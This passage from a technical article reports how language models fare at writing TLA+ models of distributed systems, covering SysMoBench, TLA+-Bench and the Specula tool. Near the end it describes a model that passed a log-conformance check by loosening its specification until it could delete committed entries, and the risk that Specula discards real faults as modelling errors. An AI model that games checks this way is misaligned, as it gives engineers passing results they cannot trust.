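| Syntax | 100% if the whole model parses, 50% if only its separate actions do |
| Run-time behaviour | share of the model's actions that TLC executes without errors |
| Conformance | share of the program's logged actions that the model reproduces without a mismatch |
| Invariants | share of expert-written properties that hold in the model |

A model with syntax errors goes no further, and one that TLC cannot run receives no score for conformance or invariants. The best of the four language models tested in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, did well only on the simple system:

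| System and method | Syntax | Run-time | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, direct prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft, direct prompt | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd Raft, translated statement by statement | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |

On Etcd Raft, none of the other three language models reached the conformance stage. The last row also shows that a model can satisfy most invariants while barely resembling the program. Dubray reports an extreme case, a lock model that never left its initial state and satisfied all three invariants. Properties that require progress are harder to satisfy this way. In SysMoBench, models written from a direct prompt violated 41.9% of these properties, compared with 8.3% of the safety properties.

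A review on the blog emptysqua.re points out another weakness of the invariant score. If the system itself is buggy, a faithful model would violate the invariants and lose points.

The benchmark's team reran it with newer language models and reported the results in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. The leading language models still averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, despite near-perfect syntax. They tended to write the textbook version of a protocol. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service, a server keeps only the latest vote from each peer, but one generated model kept the old votes too, which allowed states the real system never enters. In the same model, a server rejected messages from a later election round. The real server advances its own round and then processes the message, so the model also lacked states that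 occur in every election. Missing logs also limited the evaluation. In one run, an action received no score because none of the logs covered it.

Dubray had four Claude language models write 20 JavaScript models of Etcd Raft, then tested the JavaScript models on 97 logged transitions. None passed every stage, and most got the voting rule wrong. Four written by Claude Fable 5 reproduced all 97 transitions but then violated an invariant, because they let a server that receives a certain message mark entries as committed beyond the end of its log. A correct Raft leader never sends that message, so whether this counts as an error depends on which messages the environment model allows.

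Language models also do poorly at a different task, writing a specification from an English description. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) found that the strongest model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when it was given the names to use.

Specula does much better by repeatedly testing and repairing its models. Using Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 100% at every SysMoBench stage on five further systems, while the same language model without Specula averaged 81%. Several of Specula's developers also created SysMoBench, and they wrote the invariants for these five systems.

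Specula requires a model both to accept the program's logs and to satisfy the protocol's invariants, because a language model that has to match logs may do so by making its model more permissive. In one repair, the language model's change let a server overwrite part of its own log unconditionally. The revised model accepted the program's log, but the invariant check showed that a delayed message could now delete a committed entry.

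Specula may also make the opposite mistake, which is harder to catch, of taking a real fault for a modelling error and removing the faulty run from the model. Cheng and colleagues argue that trace validation will then reject the model, but it will do so only if a log contains that run, and rare faults are the least likely to appear in logs. If Specula removed s2 from the robot's model, checking the model against the 20 uneventful deliveries would not show that s2 was missing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can stay inconsistent with the code in ways they did not catch.

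Specula has nevertheless found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, and developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 reported to them. An engineer can confirm that a bug is real by reproducing it in the program, even if the model is wrong elsewhere, but there is no such independent confirmation for a property that passes.
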